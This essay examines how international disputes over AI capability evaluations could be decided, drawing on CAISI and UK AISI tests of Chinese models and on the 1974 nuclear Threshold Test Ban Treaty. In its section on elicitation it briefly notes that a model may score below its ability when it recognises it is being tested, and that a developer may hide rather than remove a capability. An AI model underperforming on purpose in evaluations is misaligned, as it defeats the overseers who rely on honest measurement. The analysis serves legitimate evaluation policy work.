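# Who decides when states disagree about an AI model's capability tests

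## The dispute, and who could hear it today

Governments and AI companies test new AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or breaking into computers. If states ever agree to ban models with any of these abilities, someone will have to decide whether a particular model has one. That decision will be hard if two states test the same model and disagree.

In an invented case, a treaty forbids any AI model that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. A company in state B releases a model that anyone can download. State A's testing institute builds fifty replicas of office networks, gives the model eight hours on each, and reports that it broke into nine. B's institute builds its own fifty replicas and reports that the model broke into none. A's government accuses B of allowing a forbidden model. B's government replies that the model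 is legal and that A wants to get rid of a competitor. Both institutes may have done honest work, because a model often does better with more time or better tools, and the two teams may have given it different amounts of time or different tools.

This treaty sets a *behavioural threshold*, which limits what a model can do or does, regardless of how its makers built it or how much computing power they used. The institutes' tests are *capability evaluations*, which check whether, and how reliably, a model can perform a given kind of task, in this case getting into replica networks. *Elicitation* is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, time and further training.

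A treaty could limit something easier to measure. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten ways to detect violations of a treaty that limits the size of data centres or the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It estimates that the most powerful models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ operations. An outsider has some hope of checking such limits. Wasil and colleagues suggest that measuring the energy reaching a data centre could give a rough count of operations, though perhaps one accurate enough to detect only large violations.

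To measure whether a model can break into a network, somebody has to set it to work and watch, and the result depends partly on the tester's skill. A behavioural threshold still has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because it applies directly to the ability people fear. A cap would miss a dangerous model trained with little computing power and catch a harmless one that took a lot. But a behavioural threshold lets states dispute the measurement itself, as A and B do.

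### Finding, ruling and consequence

A *technical finding* is a statement of fact, including its uncertainty, by the people who ran the test. A's institute found nine successes in fifty attempts, with certain tools and a certain amount of time. B's institute saw no successes in fifty attempts, which is good evidence that the success rate under its own conditions is below about 6%, but doesn't show that the model cannot do it. A model that can get into 6% of such networks would still fail fifty times in a row about one time in twenty-two (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045, if the attempts are independent).

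A *ruling* is an authoritative decision that a state has or has not broken its obligation. It needs the finding, but someone must also decide whether an office network with last month's security updates counts as "well-defended", whether nine successes in fifty make a model "able", and whether the special tools that A's engineers wrote for the test amount to human help. B could accept every number in A's report and still argue that the treaty permits the model. Those three questions are mostly about what the states agreed to, and skill at testing models gives nobody special authority to answer them.

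The *consequence* is what happens to B afterwards. Its company might have to withdraw the model, although people who have already downloaded it would keep their copies. Other states might stop selling B computer chips. Or nothing might happen, if the treaty provides no penalty or nobody wants to impose one.

People understandably run these acts together. An institute that announces "this model crosses the red line" has issued a ruling, whether or not anyone gave it the authority to. A government that fears the consequence has a reason to attack the finding, because that is more comfortable than defending a breach. And if a ruling automatically brought heavy penalties, states would weigh those penalties when they were supposed to be voting on the facts.

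Two international bodies with long experience of contested findings have one group investigate and another rule. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors are permanent staff under a Director General, and a 35-state Board of Governors votes on whether a country is in *non-compliance*, the formal term for failing to meet treaty obligations. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the 1997 treaty banning chemical weapons. Its Technical Secretariat inspects and reports but has no vote, and an Executive Council of 41 member states votes on cases.

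A and B could settle their dispute in four ways. They could settle it between themselves, which may well mean that each keeps its own answer unless one persuades or pressures the other. They could take it to a council of states like the IAEA's Board. They could take it to an expert body, whose members are chosen for their knowledge of AI rather than sent by governments. Or they could go to a court, or to an arbitral panel whose members the two sides choose for the one case. International courts can generally hear a dispute between states only if both have consented, either in the treaty or later. These options can also be combined. For example, experts could make the finding and leave the ruling to states, which is roughly the arrangement in Vienna and The Hague.

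### How things stand in late 2026

At present, A and B would have to settle the dispute between themselves. No treaty gives anyone jurisdiction over a dispute about what an AI model can do, and states have not agreed on a threshold for a judge to apply. The UN Security Council may take up anything it considers a threat to international peace, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, and their companies build most of the strongest models.

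Those two countries have at least begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during the September 2026 trade consultations as their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington that same week, and by the end of it the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The US calls the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the term Donald Trump prefers. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not explained what would count as an incident.

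The incident channel would be of little use to A. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). B could use it to report trouble with its model, but using it to accuse B would stretch its purpose. It is also doubtful that an ability seen only in a test counts as an "incident". As of 17 November, EconoTimes found, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident warrants notice. If Washington and Beijing have not yet defined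 what should trigger an alert, which commits nobody to anything, a threshold that can put a state in breach of a treaty is probably some way off.

Model testing came up before the November talks. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing was on the American list of topics, but EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not include it.

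Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, as Ng (2026) described in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They announced little on AI. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In an interview the next day, Bessent listed among the trip's main achievements an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's account of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not report him mentioning model testing.

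Public reporting does not make clear whether the dialogue held its November round. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the round, and the coverage of Shenzhen describes a meeting of leaders, not a working session of officials. The officials may have compared testing methods in private. That would help A and B somewhat, because institutes that test in similar ways should disagree less often, but A and B would still not know who decides when they disagree.

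It is also unclear whether the United States would accept any outside judge. When the September deal came out, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and Stan adds that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position doesn't imply consent to a judge, since two governments can coordinate on safety without either agreeing to accept anyone's ruling.

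An international court seems no more welcome. On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on peace. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, sums up its contents as UN reform, more refined fuel, a warning against nuclear war, and the view that international courts should mind their own business. Croucher is scathing about the text, and that last phrase is a paraphrase, but it suggests that three permanent members of the Security Council want international courts to do less. The summary does not mention AI.

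According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information but warned that distrust could get in the way. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Two initiatives outside the US-China track appeared in November 2026, but neither creates a body to decide disputes. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework could in principle include a body to hear disputes, but so far it is only a request. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed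 the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. They set no common risk limits, so an outside tester who found something alarming would have no agreed threshold to compare it with.

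Wasil and colleagues had noticed part of the gap earlier, and left to future work how an international AI institution should make its core decisions and handle potential violations. Their survey deals with detection and assumes an opponent trying to hide an unauthorised data centre or training run. Satellite images, customs records and whistleblowers are sensible tools against such an opponent, but they would not help much to settle the dispute between A and B, who both have access to the model and disagree about what it can do.

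## Finding out why two evaluators disagree

Before anyone rules on A's complaint, it would help to know why A's institute saw nine break-ins and B's saw none. Two evaluators, a government agency and a company, have already had a similar public disagreement over a Chinese model, and both published enough for outsiders to trace most of it. No treaty forbade that model, so they differed only over how advanced it was.

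In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released it as an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI read DeepSeek's own figures as placing it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old.

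*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) estimated from reasoning tests that DeepSeek's model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months", not two. So the two sides were closer than "eight against two" suggests, and some of the gap comes from how CAISI read DeepSeek's data.

### The scores behind the gap

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. CAISI used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the list in advance, so it could not quietly drop the tests on which DeepSeek did well. Two were *held out*, meaning their questions are not public, so it would be hard for a developer to train on the answers. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract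 puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

For tasks that take many steps, CAISI let every model issue commands through the same simple software, called a *scaffold*, and capped the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each model could read and write. The cap was one million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking tasks, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix real faults in published code. Each token a model wrote counted as one, and each token it read counted as a small fraction of one.

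| Benchmark (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing code) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles, held out) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
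| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| CAISI's overall score (points) | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

On six of the nine tests, V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. On PortBench, the hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2, it was 33 to 39 points behind. CAISI had also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a mistake in how it was running the model. Since V4 Pro looked nearly level on the public tests even when CAISI ran them, the choice of tasks probably explains most of the disagreement, more than differences in how they were run.

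DeepSeek's model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified but only 44% on PortBench. That drop alone is poor evidence that DeepSeek trained the model on the public questions, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell by almost the same amount, from 73% to 41%. A simpler explanation is that SWE-Bench Verified has become too easy to separate a middling model from a very good one, while PortBench is still hard enough to do so. Leaked questions may still have helped both models.

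The same pattern had appeared in late 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model slightly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%) and lost badly on a set of hacking tasks (40.0% to 73.5%). Anyone could have described the model as level with GPT-5 or far behind it by choosing which benchmark to cite.

### What a score of 800 means

To get from nine percentages to one number, CAISI used a method inspired by *item response theory*, which statisticians developed for school and university exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Model *i* has an ability θᵢ, task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

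p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability θᵢ equals a task's difficulty δⱼ, the model has an even chance of success. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), so when two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures, which it can do even if some models haven't taken every test. This evaluation covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

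CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points, so under CAISI's statistical model, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro had an even chance, and about 43% of those V4 Pro solved one time in twenty. CAISI then converts the gap into months by looking up when American models had reached a score similar to V4 Pro's.

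CAISI gives each of these two scores a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the ratio could be anywhere from about 11 to about 18. That range accounts for chance in the answers but not for how the result might have differed with nine other benchmarks.

The raw percentages show a much smaller gap than 14 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times V4 Pro's on the hacking puzzles, and about one and a half times on SWE-Bench Verified. This is partly because an average hides differences on single tasks. If half the tasks in a benchmark are trivial for both models and the other half are nearly impossible for both, their averages will be almost the same, even if the odds on every task differ fourteenfold. A judge who saw only the averages would therefore think the models much closer than a judge who saw only the overall score.

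The weighting matters as well. CAISI weighted domains equally, and benchmarks equally within each domain. Hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each. Applying CAISI's rule to these nine tests alone therefore gives half the weight to the three on which V4 Pro did badly (a fifth, a fifth and a tenth). That isn't obviously unfair, because tests that every model passes do little to show which is ahead. But weighting all nine equally would give those three a third of the weight.

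Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributed the large gap to those three tests and noted that CAISI had run only a subset of the hacking puzzles on V4 Pro and extrapolated the rest. They also objected to the scaffold, which gave models a command line and a loop with a fixed budget, because developers train their models to work inside richer tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. They wanted evaluators to give each model the tools and style of prompt that suit it. I doubt anyone can tell from the published scores whether that would narrow the gap, because the American models might gain as much or more. The two critics disagree about how far open models are behind closed ones. Brand thinks they are close, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

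A more technical worry is that the formula assumes every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. A fuller version, p = σ(a(θ − δ)), gives each task its own sharpness, *a*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the equal-sharpness assumption on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. The data rejected it on all eight, with sharpness varying about tenfold within each benchmark. If CAISI's tasks vary like that, no single ratio describes the gap. A difference in ability that means 14 to 1 on an average task would mean about 4 to 1 where *a* is a half and about 200 to 1 where *a* is two. The paper's benchmarks measure such things as whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the result doesn't transfer directly to hacking or programming. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues,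 2026) raises the broader doubt that data from AI benchmarks often look unlike the exam data for which statisticians built these methods. CAISI said it chose the equal-sharpness formula because the formula is simple and predicts well.

Other evaluators' estimates mostly fell between those of the two sides. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. It found V4 Pro comparable on short tasks to a model released five months earlier, but on a long simulated attack V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been the best of its day. Epoch AI, a research group with its own aggregate index, estimates that the leading open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations cites estimates of a seven-month American lead over China.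 These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because each covers a different set of tasks or models. Eleven days before CAISI's report, Lambert (2026) complained in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single "distance" hides which abilities the models have.

### Kimi K3 and the Chinese coverage

A second case looks at first like a national disagreement. Moonshot released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. CAISI and the British institute tested its hacking ability together and, a week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it performed "significantly below" the strongest recent models. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three days before the assessment was published, China Daily's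 *Kimi K3 gets high evaluation scores* (2026) had reported that the model ranked third in the world.

Both can be true, because a model can rank near the top in general ability and still be mediocre at a specialised skill. China Daily was citing the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines about ten tests of general ability. ExploitBench tests only hacking. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets towards taking control through each. Nobody in the Chinese article disputed a hacking score, because none had appeared yet.

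The joint assessment also has limits. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking score from ExploitBench alone, which left a wide margin. They also didn't name the American models behind the average. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, had listed a best ExploitBench score of 57.2%, for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Stronger models, a different set-up or both must account for the jump to 76.2%, but an outsider can't tell which. GLM-5.2's own score rose from 21.4%, with a stated margin of 0.9 points, to 24.4% over the same two weeks. That change is small, but it would be enough to move the model across a treaty threshold set at 23%.

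The ranking seems more reliable than the exact scores. Irregular, a security company with its own tasks, also found Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, though Kimi K3 produced no verified solution in the hardest set. CAISI and the British institute each published an assessment of GLM-5.2. Both found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, though the British comparison was for short tasks. This agreement is encouraging, but the two institutes work closely together, and CAISI runs its agent tests on software that the British institute develops. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, warns that shared tasks and protocols can produce shared errors, so agreement between two such testers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones.

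### Which way each difference pushes

If A and B compared notes, they would probably find several differences. It helps to know whether each one would raise or lower B's score, because a difference that should have raised the score can't explain why it was lower.

The choice of tasks can raise or lower a score, as V4 Pro's results show, while more elicitation generally raises it. When CAISI ran the mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, it included a short instruction the developer recommended on how to lay out an answer. Without that instruction, scores were 5–10% lower, on problems the model evidently knew how to solve. The British institute said its results probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it had not tried to tune its methods to them.

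Better tools and bigger budgets also tend to raise scores. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified are usually lower than other evaluators', and suspects that its system prompt, scaffold and token limits are the reason. The effect of a bigger budget on rankings is less predictable. Costa cites evidence that a fixed budget can change how systems rank. But when the British institute raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models as before.

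Two models given the same number of tokens can also cost very different amounts to run. The British institute estimated that one run of its long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with V4 Pro. If A is worried about a criminal with a fixed amount to spend, giving each model one attempt is the wrong comparison.

Leaked test questions raise a model's score without raising the ability being tested. Evaluators usually protect against this with held-out tasks, but then outsiders, including the accused state, can't inspect them.

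Safeguards lower a score when they are on. Developers of closed models add filters that block dangerous requests, and for the hacking tests CAISI and its British partner used versions of the American models with those filters off, to measure the most the models could do. The public can't get these versions, so ordinary users of the American models can't fully reach the ability behind the 76.2% score. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its 32.2% reflects what anyone who downloads it would get. Testing open-weight models without safeguards makes sense because users can remove them. Whether it makes sense for closed models depends on whether the treaty limits the model itself or the service that the public can use.

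Evaluators need a rule for handling refusals, even those that seem harmless. V4 Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, and the British testers asked again until it complied. A team that counted each refusal as a failure would have rated the model as less capable.

The two sides may also have tested different versions of the model, which can push the result either way. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai seems to serve that form to its own users, after checking on two benchmarks that compression had not noticeably hurt its performance. It also ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers, and warned that the developers' online services might give different results. Finally, a model may score below its ability when it recognises that it is being tested.

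The practical way to separate these causes is to change one thing at a time. B's team could run A's networks with B's tools, then B's networks with A's tools, and see which swap changes the result. CAISI's check on GPQA-Diamond was a small version of this. Both sides ran the same benchmark and got the same result, so they could look elsewhere for the cause. Statistics can help explain the remaining differences. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how an explicit statistical model can split the variation in a set of results among its sources and estimate how hard each task was.

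Governments have some practice at comparing test methods. In a November 2024 pilot run by the international network of AI safety institutes, American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They reported that small differences in method, and in how a host had optimised the model to run efficiently, could affect the results. The pilot covered subjects much less contentious than hacking, such as academic knowledge and performance in several languages. A later exercise in 2025 did include hacking tasks, and its organisers concentrated more on problems of method than on scores. China was not among the network's founding members, so these exercises have given the United States and China little practice at comparing methods with each other, though they are the two states most likely to need it.

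### Successes, failures and incentives

Some disagreements would remain after all this, and then a success should count for more than a failure. A model that really breaks into a network has shown that it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have given it poor tools, too little time or too few attempts.

Kimi K3's results show how easily a tester could miss a capability by running too few attempts. The British institute's long simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, but Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a team that stopped after five attempts would have seen no success 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), and could truthfully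 have reported that the model never finished.

The two institutes concluded from that single success that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. They did not extend the claim to well-defended networks, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The success would therefore prove that the model has some ability to attack networks, but not that anyone had violated A and B's treaty, which forbids breaking into a well-defended network.

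So B has to challenge A's nine break-ins directly, perhaps by showing that the model had seen the solutions in training, that A's engineers did the hard part, or that the networks were not well defended. Running another fifty tests that fail would not refute them. A's claim is easier to support in one respect, because A can share complete logs of the nine attacks for others to check and repeat, while no comparable log can show that a model lacks an ability.

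This gives A an advantage it could abuse by adding custom tools and spending more money until something worked. By then, the success might be due more to A's engineers than to the model. Whoever writes the threshold should decide how much effort to allow.

A prohibition would also change developers' incentives. At present they gain from high scores. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. If a treaty banned models above some level, developers would want their models to score below it. DeepSeek's own figures would then have counted against it, and it could have cited CAISI's in its defence.

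A low hacking score can already be a selling point. In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The announcement gives no reason to doubt the reduction, but a treaty body would want to know whether the model had lost the ability or only stopped showing it, and whether someone who downloaded the model could restore the ability with further training. It couldn't determine either from a low score on a standard test.

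Much of CAISI's design guards against exaggerated capability. Held-out questions catch a developer who trained on the answers, and a benchmark list fixed in advance stops a tester from picking flattering results. Neither would catch a developer who wanted its model to look weak. Testing every model with the same budget and the same simple scaffold makes the comparison fair, but it can leave a model well short of its best performance, which is what testers have to measure to enforce a prohibition. A's institute would need to push B's model as hard as a determined attacker would, using tools suited to that model, and B would have good reason to call that unfair.

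## Writing a threshold that a body can rule on

B would have less to complain about if the two states had agreed, before either ran any tests, how hard a tester may push a model. Their treaty leaves almost everything open, so a council applying it would have to invent the missing rules during a case, when every state on the council already knew which rules would help B.

### What the drafters have to settle

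The drafters need to fix the task, the test conditions, the permitted elicitation, the burden of proof and the *decision rule*, which turns a measured result into "crossed", "not crossed" or "undecided". A and B might have written something like this:

| Item | A possible clause |
|---|---|
| Task | Copy a marked file from an office network that meets a published specification, with security updates under 30 days old and working alarms |
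| Test conditions | 500 networks, picked at random from a sealed pool; the model's safeguards off |
| Elicitation | Any publicly available tools; up to $1,000 of computing per attempt; no further training; no human hints after the start |
| Decision rule | "Crossed" if the success rate is above 10% by more than a stated margin |
| Burden of proof | The accusing state must show that the model is over the limit |

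Negotiators would argue over each of these invented figures. The $1,000 budget is an assumption about how much an attacker would spend. It may be about right for a criminal gang, but an intelligence service would spend far more, and a model that stays under the limit at $1,000 could exceed it at $100,000. The ban on further training is also debatable. People who download an open-weight model can train it themselves, so a test without training may understate what they could do with it. But if the test allowed unlimited training, the finding would depend heavily on the skill of A's engineers.

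Prompts need a rule too, because changing them can significantly change a score. Scholefield, Martin and Barten note this in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties. One solution is to let both states submit prompts and tools within the budget and count the higher score. B could not then keep the score low by using weak methods, and the budget would limit the resources A could use to raise it.

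A 10% success rate is also a strange threshold when attempts are cheap. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries is well below it, but someone who can afford a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). It may make more sense to limit what a model can achieve for a fixed sum of money, however many attempts that buys.

Some drafters avoid these questions by capping the computing power used in training, as in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). States that want to limit performance can learn from an earlier attempt, in which states agreed on the number and the unit but had not settled how to read the instrument.

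### One reading, two yields

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007) describes how the delegations left the number blank in the draft for the two leaders to fill in.

The number they chose had little to do with what could be measured. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. Henry Kissinger then raised the American offer because the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 probably won because it disrupted the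 American weapons program least.

A kiloton is at least a physical unit. The difficulty was measuring a Soviet explosion from outside the Soviet Union. An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, and seismologists convert the size of the first waves to arrive, the *P waves*, into a magnitude, m_b, on a logarithmic scale. They then estimate the yield Y, in kilotons, from a formula fitted to explosions of known size:

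m_b = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants a and b depend on the rock. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give these versions for the main American and Soviet test sites:

- Nevada: m_b = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m_b = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Suppose stations around the world read their instruments correctly and agree on a magnitude of 6.08. By the Semipalatinsk formula, log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ 2.17, so the explosion was about 149 kilotons, just under the legal limit. By the Nevada formula, log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 ≈ 2.67, so it was about 464 kilotons, three times the limit.

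The two sites differ because the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy in P waves, while the rock under Semipalatinsk is old and cold and transmits them strongly. American officials had reason to know that such differences mattered. Van der Vink and Paine recount that in 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, for which the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

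To use the Nevada formula on Soviet tests, the US government therefore had to subtract a correction from each magnitude. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, criticize the government for choosing 0.2 in 1977, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. The magnitudes of the largest Soviet tests rose to about 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect in 1976. Putting 6.2 into Evernden and Marsh's curve for large Nevada explosions, log₁₀ Y = 1.25 m_b − 4.95, shows how much the estimated yield depended on the correction.

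| Correction subtracted from 6.2 | Yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 631 |
| 0.2 | 355 |
| 0.35 | 230 |
| 0.45 | 173 |
| 0.5 | 150 |

Even the scientists who thought Washington was overestimating yields did not agree on the correction. Evernden and Marsh preferred 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, which put the largest tests there at about 175 kilotons on average. They suspected that small errors in the curve or differences in the rock explained the remaining excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 rather than 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used 0.35 with their own calibration and found that the six largest tests averaged about 153.

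They did have a useful check in surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock and so give an estimate that does not depend on the disputed correction. Evernden and Marsh found that P waves, read by the Nevada formula, gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did for the same Soviet explosions, which pointed to an error in the formula.

### From a reading to an accusation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The magnitudes seemed too high, and they had jumped about two years after the limit took effect, as if the Soviets had complied at first and then stopped. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, reported a more innocent possibility, that the Soviets had moved their larger tests from their Arctic site to Semipalatinsk.

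The study also found that, depending on the correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had a best estimate above 150 kilotons, and that the same method put about as many American tests above the limit. Because measurements scatter, if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half its explosions will read higher. Statistical studies at Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance, so the administration's ruling went further than its own experts' findings.

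Some of the confusion came from how officials described uncertainty. The Pentagon told senators that seismic estimates had a "factor-of-two" uncertainty, so a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300, which made cheating sound easy. But the Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton explosion would have less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and that three such explosions would all be measured that low about once in 64,000 times. A cheat cannot know in advance which way a random error will fall. A *systematic* error, such as a wrong correction for the rock, is more dangerous because it shifts every reading in the same direction and so doesn't average out.

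### Agreeing on a measurement

The treaty's protocol included a way to correct the systematic error. Each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two past explosions from each distinct testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas. But this exchange was due only after ratification, and the US Senate held back partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough without this data. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988.

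Data from the accused state would not have satisfied everyone anyway, since the original protocol gave no independent way to check it. The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. They calculate the yield from the speed of the crushing and the properties of the rock. The method had a stated uncertainty of a factor of 1.3, but it required foreign staff and equipment at each test.

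In 1974 the United States had accepted a factor of two, but now it wanted 1.3. Many people suspected it had chosen that standard because its preferred machine could meet it. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismic methods could also reach 1.3 at a properly calibrated Soviet site.

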